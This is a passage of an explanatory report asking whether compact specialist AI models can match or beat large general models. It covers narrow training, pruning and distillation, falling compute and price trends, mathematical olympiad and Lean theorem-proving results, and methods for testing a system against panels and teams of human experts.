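Reasoning can also make each try better, for example when a model works through a calculation in steps instead of guessing the result. A long input can help too. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) compared models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters at sorting bank customers' messages into categories. The larger model did better with a small or moderate number of worked examples in the input, but the smaller one caught up when the number was very large, partly because the larger one got worse.

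Extra reasoning does little when a model lacks a fact. Li compared 30 models with and without a thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Thinking raised their factual scores by an average of 2.3 points, about as much as 40% more parameters would. It helped most with moderately obscure facts and not at all with the most obscure. Thinking probably helps a model recall something it has stored, much as running through the alphabet can help a person remember a name.

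### Why narrow training can fail

A developer who wants the smallest possible specialist cannot always get one by training a network only on its domain. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) built an artificial task on which this approach fails.

Each input was a string of 68 zeros and ones. The first 4 digits were switches, and each switch had its own secret set of 4 positions among the other 64 digits. With one switch on, the network had to output whether the number of ones in that switch's positions was odd or even. With all four on, it had to do the same for all 16 positions together.

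The hard task is easy to solve by combining the answers to the simple ones. If three of the four sets contain an odd number of ones and the other contains an even number, the total is odd. A network can therefore compute the four small answers in its first layer and combine them in its second.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the hard one. Within 2 billion examples, 27 learned the hard task, usually after fewer than 200 million. They trained another 40 on the hard task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples, even though the hard task made up all of their examples and only a fifth of those in the mixture.

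They failed because finding only some of the positions doesn't improve accuracy on this task. A network that has found 15 of the 16 still does no better than a coin toss, since the last digit changes the answer half the time. Training works by small improvements, and here there are almost none to find. The simple tasks let the network find the positions four at a time, and there are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 positions out of 64, compared with about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

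Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived, and point out that nobody needs to train a self-driving car on a broad collection of text. AlphaZero learned chess from chess alone. It may have learned simple lessons first, because in self-play its first opponent was as weak as it was. The experiment shows that breadth is sometimes necessary, but not how often real skills have this structure.

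Some evidence from ordinary text suggests that broad training reduces the amount of specialised data a model needs, though it isn't strictly necessary. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports on 12 models of 20 to 300 million parameters that were trained without any documents on astronomy, in the programming language Rust or in Chinese, and then given the missing subject. Eleven of them made up half of the lost accuracy with 1.9 to 7.5% of the subject text that an untrained network needed. This saving would matter a great deal for a rare disease with a few hundred published cases, but hardly at all for chess, where a program can generate as many games as it needs.

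The same researchers removed the names of countries' capitals from the training data of 7-billion-parameter models and restored them at different stages. Late in training, the models learned the capitals with as little as 1 or 2% of the text an untrained model needed. When the researchers assigned each country the wrong capital, a late-stage model needed 12 times as much text as it did for the true ones. The model had evidently learned a lot about which cities belong to which countries before the researchers restored the capitals.

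### Cutting a specialist out of a larger model

If breadth is useful only during training, a developer could train a broad model and then prune it, which means removing the parts the specialist doesn't need. Pruning would be simple if one group of neurons (the network's basic computing units) handled Python and another handled Roman history.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on networks that had learned two unrelated hard tasks, A and B, of the same odd-or-even kind. They removed neurons, starting with those that mattered least to task A, and stopped at the point where a little more training could still restore A. In many networks, a little training also restored some of task B, so the two tasks must have shared neurons. The amount of overlap varied with the random numbers from which training started.

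Michaud and colleagues separated the tasks better with a different kind of training. They continued to train a network on task A, with a penalty that pushed all of a neuron's connections towards zero together unless the neuron was useful. They could then remove more neurons while the network kept its ability to do task A, and it did not regain its ability to do task B.

They also compared pruning with distillation, first on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The specialist had to recognise only even digits, with 97% accuracy. Pruning a large network needed fewer training examples than distilling it into a new one and produced smaller specialists. The other methods could not reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 neurons in the network's inner layers.

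For language models, the narrow task was to predict the next token in Python files. Michaud and colleagues prepared three kinds of specialist:

- a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, pruned and then trained further on Python
- new networks of nine sizes, distilled from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters
- new networks of the same nine sizes, trained on Python alone.

For a given size and amount of Python text, the pruned models predicted best by a wide margin. But after enough further training, a model pruned at random did as well as one stripped of the parts least important for Python. Information about Python was apparently spread throughout the original model.

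The comparison with distillation is less decisive than it looks, because the pruned model started with parameters that Meta had already trained on a huge collection of text, whereas the distilled networks started from random numbers. This head start probably explains most of the difference. Developers of specialists such as QED-Nano distill a large model into a small one that already has broad training. Michaud and colleagues cite earlier work in which this approach helped substantially, but they did not test it themselves. They also used a simple pruning method and measured how well the models predicted code, which is easier than writing working programs.

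Either way, the compact specialist depends on a broader model for its starting parameters, its worked examples or both. A 4-billion-parameter system that runs on a laptop may exist only because someone first trained a much larger one in a data centre. KataGo and Stockfish show that this isn't true of every domain, but both play games with exact rules and don't need to process written language.

How small a specialist can be may depend on what makes large models capable. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. If a large model's ability consists of many separate skills, a developer should in principle be able to transfer just the few a specialist needs. If the ability comes from a single general method of reasoning, a specialist may need nearly all of that method, and a narrow system as strong as the general one could be hard to make small.

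### How fast are the requirements falling?

Researchers have measured the decline in several ways, and the rates are not interchangeable.

| Source | What it measures | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Price of a fixed test score | Falls 13-fold a year |
| Ho and colleagues | Training computation for a fixed ability | Falls about 6-fold a year |
| *Densing Law of LLMs* | Parameters for a fixed test score | Falls about 12-fold a year |
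| *Intelligence per Watt* | Accuracy per unit of electrical power | Rose 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025 |
| Li | Factual knowledge for a fixed number of parameters | No measurable change |

The price figure comes from the research group Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Prices fall fastest just after a score is first reached, by 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. Price is only a rough guide to model size, because competition and better use of hardware also lower it, as Genewein and colleagues point out.

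*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests into a single scale of ability and estimates how the training computation needed to reach a given level changes over time. Its central estimate is a 6-fold fall each year, but the range runs from no fall to 50-fold. The analysis excludes distilled models, which matter most for compact specialists, because the computation used to train a distilled model doesn't include what went into training its teacher.

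*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) assigns a density of 2 to a model with 4 billion parameters that scores as well as a reference model with 8 billion. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the original estimate used 29 open models and found that density doubled about every 3.3 months. That rate can't have lasted long. Over three years, it would let a model with fewer than 40 million parameters match one that had 70 billion at the start. Li mentions a popular example in which a 7-billion-parameter model of 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model of 2023, only a tenfold reduction.

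Some of the reduction may not be real. *Small models, big threats* (2026) found the same trend in more than 5,000 open models, but warned that developers may have tuned models to the tests. Li found no trend on tests of obscure facts, which are harder to prepare for. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the score at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If knowledge had followed the density trend, the gain would have been about 1.3 points a month.

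*Intelligence per Watt* (2025), a Stanford study, compares models that people can run at home, with up to 20 billion active parameters, against leading models on a million real questions and requests. The local models successfully answered 88.7% of them, according to *Small Is Beautiful* (2026), a blog post that quotes the study at length. Their gains between 2023 and 2025 were very uneven. Their success rate rose from 8% to 32% on the second-hardest of five levels of reasoning problems, but only from 3.3% to 4.7% on the hardest, or about two more problems out of 134.

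Ordinary hardware is improving. *Small Is Beautiful* also describes an Nvidia chip, announced in June 2026, that can run a 120-billion-parameter model on a laptop, and a desktop computer costing about $94,000 that runs trillion-parameter models. At 8 bits per parameter, the laptop's model could hold up to 30 gigabytes of facts. A specialist too large to be compact today may be compact in a few years with the same number of parameters.

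### Matching a known level and setting a new one

All the falling curves begin after some system has reached the level they track. Roodman and Bye could not have plotted the price of a 75% score before a model achieved it. By the time a small model reaches that score, its developers know it is possible, and they can often train on a larger model's answers. Developers who want a small model to surpass every existing system have no stronger model to provide those answers.

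Leading models have also improved partly by using more computation. Ho and colleagues estimate that the models' ability rose by 0.55 units a year, and that better methods would have added about 0.3 units a year with training computation held fixed. The estimate for better methods ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, so computation may have contributed most of the progress or very little. Genewein and colleagues think that more advanced AI may need much more computation, and that much useful work may need these larger models.

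Small systems sometimes reach a new level of performance. Little Dragon, with 8 billion parameters, found faster programs than the search that had produced its training examples. But it could measure the speed of every program it wrote, so it could improve without relying on a better model. Unlike a falling price, this kind of experiment is evidence that a compact specialist can lead its field.

Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, suspects that the size needed for most practical purposes is well below that of the largest models. A narrow superintelligence has to meet a harder requirement than being useful, since it must outperform human experts, but it doesn't have to outperform every other machine. Once a large model clearly outperforms experts in some domain, the trends suggest that a much smaller one could do so before long. In 2025, Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights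 and gradient updates of 2025* put the delay between the leading models and the best open models that run on a home graphics card at a year or less on several general tests. The delay should be longest in domains that depend on obscure facts, unless the small model can look them up.

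## Do large general models overtake specialists?

Large general models have repeatedly overtaken specialists in programming and mathematics, often within a year or two. A specialist usually beats the general model its developers started from, and later general models then usually beat the specialist. But most of these later models are too large to count as compact, and specialised training still gives a clear advantage at a fixed size.

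### The case for specialising

Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that specialists should outperform general models because resources are limited. Capacity that a model uses for one task is not available for another, and a system that divided finite resources among infinitely many tasks would have nothing left for each. Evolution involves a similar trade-off, since an organism that copes with many environments rarely has the ideal traits for any one of them. Training a model on one task can also make it worse at another. For these reasons, Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that an AI built to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would predict protein structures as well as a specialist.

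They make one exception, for general systems that specialise internally, and they include the many language models that use only some of their parameters at each step. This is a large concession, because if a general model can contain its own specialists, a large enough one could match a separate specialist in every field its developers care about.

### What No Free Lunch rules out

The mathematical part of the argument is the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns methods that look for the best of a finite set of options by trying them one at a time. For any two such methods, *a* and *b*,

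Σ P(y | f, m, a) = Σ P(y | f, m, b).

Here *f* is a rule that gives each option a score, *m* is the number of different options tried so far, *y* is the list of scores those options received, and the sum runs over every possible *f*. This means that if all scoring rules are equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average, including picking options at random.

A related theorem covers learning from examples. Suppose a forecaster sees whether three days were wet or dry and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible four-day records. The rule "same as yesterday" is right for 8 of them, and so is "opposite of yesterday", so neither is better when averaged over all records. In most real places the first rule is right more often, because wet days tend to follow wet days.

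The average in the theorem consists almost entirely of problems with no pattern to learn. Fewer than one in 500 strings of zeros and ones can be compressed by even ten bits, and the rest are close to pure noise. The problems people care about are a tiny and very unusual subset of all possible problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues first use the theorem against definitions of AGI that cover anything computable, and that argument succeeds. They also use it to support specialists in general, on the grounds that an algorithm wins by fitting its target problem. This is true, but the theorem doesn't determine how broad the target can be. Medicine, law and engineering share language, arithmetic and reasoning about causes, so one model's assumptions might suit all three. The general case for specialists therefore has to rest on the argument from limited resources, which doesn't depend on the theorem.

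### Are people specialists?

Goldfeder and colleagues also claim that human intelligence is specialised. Walking is easy for people and hard for machines, while chess is the reverse, because human ancestors needed to walk but not to play chess. On this view, people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive the tasks they are unable to do.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected in December 2025 that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. They hold that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. With enough time, memory and data, they argue, the brain could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, and that the brain's limited memory, time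 and attention restrict it to a minute fraction of possible problems, whatever it could learn in principle.

The reply is fair but limited, and it undermines their use of No Free Lunch. If everything people do falls within a tiny fraction of possible problems, a model that covers all human work needs to fit only that fraction. People are also quite general within that fraction. The same brain can learn law, carpentry and chess, although it will never be very good at chess.

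### Transfer and larger budgets

The opposing argument, in favor of general models, is that skills transfer between fields and that broad training keeps improving. The experiments on withheld subjects support the first claim, since networks with broad training needed much less text to learn about astronomy or Rust.

General developers also usually have far larger budgets than specialist developers, although the argument from limited resources assumes equal budgets. Suppose a specialist's developer uses one unit of computation to train on mathematics, while a general developer uses 100 units and devotes 2% of them to mathematics. The general model then gets twice as much mathematical training, plus any benefit that transfers from the other 98%. General developers can afford this because they spread the cost over customers in every field.

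Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", often cited in support of general models, observes that methods that use growing computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a domain. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this but distinguish knowledge of a domain from concentration on it. They argue that developers may need to know less and less about proteins, but a protein model still gains from training only on proteins. AlphaZero illustrates the distinction because it had no human chess knowledge beyond the rules, yet each version trained on only one type of game.

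Competitive programming provided an early test. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI fine-tuned its reasoning model o1 on programming and added a hand-designed procedure for choosing among thousands of candidate programs. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, this specialist scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its next reasoning model, o3, had scored about 396 on the same problems without the hand-designed procedure, enough for gold. In training, o3 had learned to write a slow, simple program and check its faster one against it, so it had learned for itself part of what engineers had built for the specialist. However, its training had also included a great deal of code.

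### The Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 to 2026

The IMO is a better test because several kinds of system have attempted it each year, on new problems.

| Year | System | Kind | Score out of 42 | Gold cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Specialists | 28 | 29 |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | General model with extra mathematical training | 35 | 35 |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | General reasoning model | 35 | 35 |
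| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 and Celia | Language models | 42 each | 29 |
| 2026 | Nvidia's Nemotron system | General model and two specialists made from it | 30 | 29 |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | General model | 42 (unofficial) | 29 |
| 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | General model, 284 billion parameters | 30 (unofficial) | 29 |
| 2026 | Qwen 3.6 | General model, 35 billion parameters | 16 (unofficial) | 29 |

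Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. AlphaProof's network had only about 3 billion parameters, but for the hardest problems, it trained on variations of each one for up to three days, using far more hardware than a compact system has.

In 2025, two general models read the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems in English and solved five of the six within the contest's time limit. OpenAI said that its model was not specific to the IMO and relied on general-purpose techniques, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Google's model was less purely general because it had extra training on theorem proving, a collection of good solutions to consult and some hints on how to approach IMO problems.

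Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the two golds did not show that general models had overtaken AlphaProof. The US team coach Evan Chen rates each problem's difficulty on a scale where 50 is "brutal". AlphaProof had solved a 40 in 2024. In 2025, the five problems that the general models solved rated 25 or less and the one they failed rated 50, so the contest had no problem comparable to the 40. DeepSeek's specialist mathematical model soon reached gold level on the same problems, according to The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*, and some much smaller specialists have since done the same.

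Language models from the Chinese companies RedNote and Huawei achieved perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), as did only seven of the 666 human contestants (HotNews.ro, *Premieră*, 2026). *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that RedNote's dots-note-3.0 is the lightest of three related models, but that doesn't mean it is small. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that IMO graders marked these two entries, whereas four other perfect scores came from an investor's test in which AI agents did the marking.

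*AutoFyn Technical Report* (Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful unofficial test of models that anyone can use. Only complete arguments received full marks, a different leading model audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 scored 42, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40 or 42 depending on the software around it. GLM 5.2, the weakest model tested, rose from 20.7 to 32.0 with better software and no further training, crossing the gold cutoff.

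### Was DeepSeek V4 Flash a gold medallist?

The closest claimed example of a compact generalist comes from the software company Cline, in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026). Cline gave the 2026 IMO problems to eight models and reported that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff, for 12 cents. Cline said the model had no special olympiad training, but gave no evidence about what DeepSeek had trained it on.

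The score is less reliable than the official ones. Cline ran several attempts and added up the best result on each problem, whereas a contestant hands in one set of answers. Language models did the grading, but they seem reasonable graders, since they gave GLM 5.2 a score of 21 and Claude Fable 5 a score of 41, close to what Hasan and colleagues found with the models' usual software. Selecting the best attempts is the bigger problem, because V4 Flash would miss the medal if it scored two points lower. It is probably near gold level, but whether it would win gold in a single official attempt is unknown.

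V4 Flash isn't compact either. It uses only 13 billion parameters for each token, but all 284 billion must be in memory. Even at half a byte each, they take up 142 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of five or six ordinary graphics processors.

Cline's result for Qwen 3.6 is more relevant to small systems. This general model has 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and scored 16, the same as the median human contestant. The specialist SU-01, which is slightly smaller, scored 35 on the 2025 problems. The comparison is rough, because marks were easier to get in 2025 and SU-01 needed repeated checking and repair to reach that score.

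Nvidia's entry allows a cleaner comparison because its specialists and its general model are the same size, 550 billion parameters. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of the general model on proofs and trained another by reinforcement learning. Each version then worked alone on 30 problems worth 210 points in total, writing, checking and revising proofs for up to eight rounds. The general model scored 162, the fine-tuned version 165 and the version trained by reinforcement learning 180.

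The specialists' lead shrank as the models revised their proofs. After one round, the proofs that had passed the general version's own check were worth 34 points, compared with 70 for the fine-tuned specialist. After eight rounds, the figures were 145 and 147, so revision made up for most of what the general model lacked in training. Combining all three versions raised the final score to 188 because the specialists solved different problems. This system still scored 12 points fewer at the IMO than the best general models did in unofficial tests.

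### Computer-checked proofs

Lean makes it possible to compare general models with AlphaProof and other specialised provers without relying on human or AI graders. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) puts general models in a simple loop. The model edits a Lean file, sees any errors after each edit, and can search Lean's mathematical library. When it submits a proof, a separate program checks it. If the proof fails, a language model summarises the progress and the mistakes, and work continues from there until the proof passes or the money runs out. The model is given no instructions on how to divide up the problem.

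In this loop, V4 Flash solved 598 of the 672 PutnamBench problems (89.0%) at about $1.08 per problem. The specialised Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 87.9% and OProver, the 32-billion-parameter specialist, solved 11.3%, although the three used very different amounts of computation. On 100 formalised research conjectures with known solutions, V4 Flash matched AlphaProof's score of 50 with a spending limit of about 30 cents per problem, and solved 64 with a limit of $4.89. On 100 advanced algebra problems, V4 Flash solved 43, the specialised prover Leanstral 1.5 solved 34 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90.

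Moalla and colleagues warn that general models may have seen some of these problems in training. They could not measure how much this helped, but where possible they used models that predate the problems or their solutions. One such model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO.

Many systems described as specialised are general models that follow a procedure designed by mathematicians or engineers. One such system, MerLean, solved 10 of 23 graduate-level theorems with Claude Opus 4.7, while a simple loop using the same model solved 9. With Opus 4.7's successor, the simple loop solved 13. The newer model therefore added four theorems to the simple loop's score, compared with the one added by MerLean's procedure. MerLean would probably have improved with the newer model too, so this result doesn't show that its procedure had become useless.

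Specialised tools still mattered a great deal. With the same general model and spending limit, the h1 loop solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems, while an older loop solved 18. The older loop made the model rewrite the whole proof after each error, and 42% of its failed compilations stopped because the proof referred to a part of the library that didn't exist.

### Research mathematics

General models have since solved problems that no specialist had solved. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and had written the results in Lean. According to Moalla and colleagues, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and exchanged millions of messages. If all of them ran throughout, that equals about a century of continuous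 work by a single agent.

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. It implies that there is no efficient way to compute a matrix's permanent, which differs from the easily computed determinant only in its plus and minus signs. An internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. OpenAI published its own proof, which takes a different approach, about six hours later, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI released nine more papers the next day, including one that settles how fast matrices can be multiplied.

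None of these projects is known to have used a compact model. The laboratories don't publish the sizes of their internal models, but one that needs thousands of copies working together clearly couldn't run on a desktop computer. The results also don't prove that the models succeeded because of their breadth, since an internal research model may have had a lot of extra training in mathematics. The only small component the projects clearly relied on was Lean's checking program, which isn't a learned model.

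Publicly available models can do some research too. Moalla and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to settle 8 of 236 targets listed as open. But ability can change sharply between models. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes giving GPT-5.5 a question that had been open since 2016. GPT-5.5 made little progress, but OpenAI's newer system solved it about a month later.

### Where a specialist stays ahead

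A specialist model is most likely to lose its lead when the work is in text or code, the training material is public and a program can check the answers. Developers of general models can then train on the same kind of task with larger budgets, as they have in olympiad mathematics and theorem proving in Lean.

Private data protects a lead better. Bridgewater's specialist learned from the decisions of the firm's own investors, which no outside developer can collect. The data also remains an advantage for longer than the model does. When a stronger base model appears, the firm can fine-tune that one instead, as Harvey did when it moved from Kimi K2.6 to Kimi K3. The specialist stays ahead, but it may get larger with each new base model.

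A fixed task with an unusual kind of input also favours the specialist. Training on more legal textbooks would not help Stockfish evaluate a chess position or GraphCast predict the wind. A general model asked for the best move in a difficult chess position would benefit from running Stockfish. Similarly, *AIProver* (2026) describes a specialised mathematical prover that general coding agents use as a tool. The general agent plans the work, breaks up the problem and checks whether each Lean statement means what the mathematician intended, while the specialist searches for the proofs.

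A specialist's low cost is a real but temporary advantage. In Harvey's test with Fireworks, the specialist cost about an eleventh as much to run as Claude. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance on other tests fell 13-fold a year on average. If prices for legal work fell at that rate, a general model would match the specialist's price in about eleven months. The specialist's developer can respond by training a cheaper specialist from a newer base model, and small base models are improving quickly. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that further fine-tuning in July 2026 lifted V4 Flash past DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro, with no change to Flash's architecture.

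## How would one test whether a system outperforms many experts?

A tester would give the system and a group of experts the same tasks and resources, then have someone mark the answers without knowing who gave them. The result depends heavily on the size of the group and how its members work together. A system can easily beat a typical expert and still lose to nine experts who vote, or to three who divide the work. In medicine, the best-known comparisons are with doctors who worked alone or in pairs, so they don't settle whether a system would outperform a larger group.

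### A procedure

The tester should settle all six of these steps before seeing any answers.

1. Fix the domain and sample the tasks. To test the diagnosis of unexplained fever, a hospital could take every tenth such patient it admits next year. If doctors picked memorable cases instead, the test would contain too many oddities, because few people remember the fever that turned out to be flu.
2. Use new tasks, or old ones that nobody has published. The system may have read published ones in training.
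3. Choose the human comparison: a typical expert, the best expert, a panel that votes, or a team that works together.
4. Match the time, tools and money available to each side.
5. Decide how to mark the answers. A proof checker is best where one exists. Otherwise the tester can wait for an outcome, such as a biopsy result, or ask experts to mark human and machine answers mixed together in one format, without names.
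6. Set the margin that would count as a win, and the number of tasks. Afterwards, report the uncertainty of the result and each side's cost per task.

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad shows what can go wrong in the first step. Epoch AI notes that the contest usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The 2025 contest had five easier problems and one very hard one, so a system that could barely solve the five would have scored 35, the same as a much better system that just failed to solve the sixth.

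The time limit can also determine whether a system outscores experts. For *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk and colleagues at METR gave AI agents and human experts the same machine learning research tasks. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Agents have improved greatly since then, but testers still need to report results at several time limits. Comparing them at equal spending may be fairer than at equal hours, because a developer can run a thousand copies of a program at once but cannot copy a human expert.

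Guidance on human baselines, the human scores that testers compare with AI scores, has become more detailed. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 baselines, identifies widespread shortcomings and provides a checklist. The checklist covers how testers design a baseline, whom they recruit, how they instruct and pay those people, and how they analyse and report the answers. Pay matters because a bored expert on a flat fee is easier to outperform. For a comparison with a team, a tester would also need to report how long its members had worked together and who made the final decisions.

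### Nine experts who vote

Suppose nine doctors each say whether a lump is cancer, and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that a majority is right is

Σ C(9, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9 − k), for k from 5 to 9,

which comes to about 90%. A system that is right 80% of the time would beat every doctor on the panel and lose to the panel.

But real experts' mistakes aren't independent. Doctors learn from the same textbooks, and an unusual tumour that fools one of them will often fool the others. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when one expert's mistake makes another's no more likely and 1 when they all go wrong together. When a tester averages the answers of *n* experts, they carry as much information as

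n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With nine experts and a correlation of 0.3, that is 9/3.4, or about 2.6. Enlarging the panel hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ. Even a thousand such experts carry the information of only 3.3.

How often the majority is right then depends on how the mistakes cluster. In one standard model, some questions are harder than others for everyone, and a majority of nine experts with a correlation of 0.3 between their mistakes is right about 76% of the time, so the system that scores 80% now beats the panel. Since nobody knows the correlation in advance, the tester can't calculate a panel's score from its members' average and has to collect the nine answers to each question and count the votes.

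Comparing a system with the best expert can mislead if the same test is used to choose that expert, because the top score partly reflects luck. If 21 equally skilled doctors, each right 70% of the time, answer 50 questions, the top scorer will typically get about 82% by luck. The tester should therefore pick the best expert on one set of tasks and compare that person with the system on another.

### Three experts who divide the work

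In a vote, every expert has to solve the whole problem, while a team can divide it among its members. Suppose a plan for a drug trial needs the right dose, the right number of patients and the right legal approvals. A pharmacologist, a statistician and a lawyer each have a 90% chance of getting their own part right, and a 20% chance on each of the other two.

- Any of them working alone produces a correct plan 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.6% of the time.
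- If each writes a complete plan and they vote, at least two of the plans are correct less than 1% of the time.
- If each does one part, the plan is correct 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time.

A system that succeeded half the time would look vastly superhuman against the individuals or the vote, and would lose to the team.

Experts who talk can also persuade each other. David Moshman and Molly Geil showed this in 1998 with a logic puzzle. Students saw four cards showing, for example, E, K, 4 and 7, and had to say which ones they needed to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7. Only 9% of the students who worked alone found it, compared with 75% of the groups after discussion. A vote among people who are right 9% of the time would almost never find the answer, but in a discussion one student with a good argument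 can convince five others.

Group discussion works best when a correct answer is easy to recognise once someone explains it. Otherwise, discussion can make a group worse, for instance if the most senior doctor speaks first and the others defer. A tester can check whether discussion helped or hurt by having members write down their own answers before they talk. The session then produces an individual score, a vote and a team score.

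A tester who can't assemble the tens of thousands of experts that Genewein and colleagues propose could instead test teams of one, three, nine and perhaps 27 and see whether scores keep rising with team size. If scores level off well below the system's, a larger team of the same kind would probably lose too.

### Is the lead real?

Suppose a system and a panel attempt the same 200 tasks, with these results.

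| | Panel right | Panel wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 125 | 25 |
| System wrong | 15 | 35 |

The system gets 150 tasks right (75%) and the panel 140 (70%), a lead of 5 points. On 160 of the tasks both succeed or both fail, so only the other 40 help to show which is better. The standard error of the lead, a measure of how much it would vary from one set of tasks to another, is

√(25 + 15 − (25 − 15)² / 200) / 200 = 0.031, or 3.1 points.

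The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 5 points, from about −1 to 11. It includes zero, so the tester has not shown that the system is better. If the two were equally good, the 40 tasks would split at least as unevenly as 25 to 15 about 15% of the time. The result doesn't show that they are equal either, because a true lead of 10 points would fit it just as well as no lead.

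If the true proportions are the ones in the table, a larger test of about 625 tasks would have an 80% chance of giving an interval entirely above zero. Giving both sides the same tasks already narrows the interval considerably. With a separate set of 200 tasks for each side, it would run from about −4 to 14, because one side might draw easier tasks.

An interval above zero shows that the system is better, but a narrow superintelligence has to be better by a stated margin. If that margin is 10 points, the whole interval must lie above 10. The interval also accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of tasks. A different panel of nine experts would have scored differently, so a careful tester would use several panels.

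### Blind prediction of protein shapes

CASP, the protein-structure contest that AlphaFold won in 2020, has followed much of this procedure since 1994. Entrants predict structures that nobody has published yet, so they can't look up the answers. Automatic programs have three days to submit a prediction and other groups have about three weeks. Independent assessors, who know each group only by a number, then compare the predictions with the measured structures.

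Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors in 2020, told *Nature* that a prediction from AlphaFold (group 427) had given his laboratory the structure of a protein in half an hour, after a decade of failed attempts. The laboratory used the prediction to interpret X-ray data that it hadn't been able to make sense of.

One weakness of CASP is that each group uses whatever computers and staff it has, so a win may partly reflect a bigger budget. The proteins also aren't a random sample, because the organisers depend on what laboratories happen to be studying. But every entrant gets the same proteins, and nobody can choose them to suit a particular entrant. Few tests of language models are as good. Yang and colleagues had a co-author mark most of their model's olympiad proofs, though they did publish the proofs and marks for others to check.

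### Microsoft's diagnostic study

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has a general language model play five doctors, who between them rank the possible diseases, choose tests, challenge the leading diagnosis, watch the cost and check the work. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) explains the method in detail. The study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 builds on that paper.

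Nori and colleagues took 304 consecutive cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and turned each into an interview. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies the findings. If a requested test isn't in the file, the model generates a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant.

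The tasks were reasonably fair to both sides. The team kept the 56 newest cases hidden from its developers until it had settled the system's design, and most of those cases were published after the underlying models' training data ended. The team also used consecutive cases, so it couldn't choose convenient ones. However, the journal picks cases because they are difficult and instructive. None of the patients was healthy or had only a trivial illness, so the study couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that wasn't there.

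OpenAI's language model o3 marked the diagnoses. MAI-DxO ran on the same model in the main comparison, so the marking could have favoured it. Microsoft's own physicians also marked 112 diagnoses, half of them made by humans, and disagreed with o3 on only five. In four of those, they thought o3 had been too strict. Biased marking is therefore very unlikely to explain a gap of 60 points.

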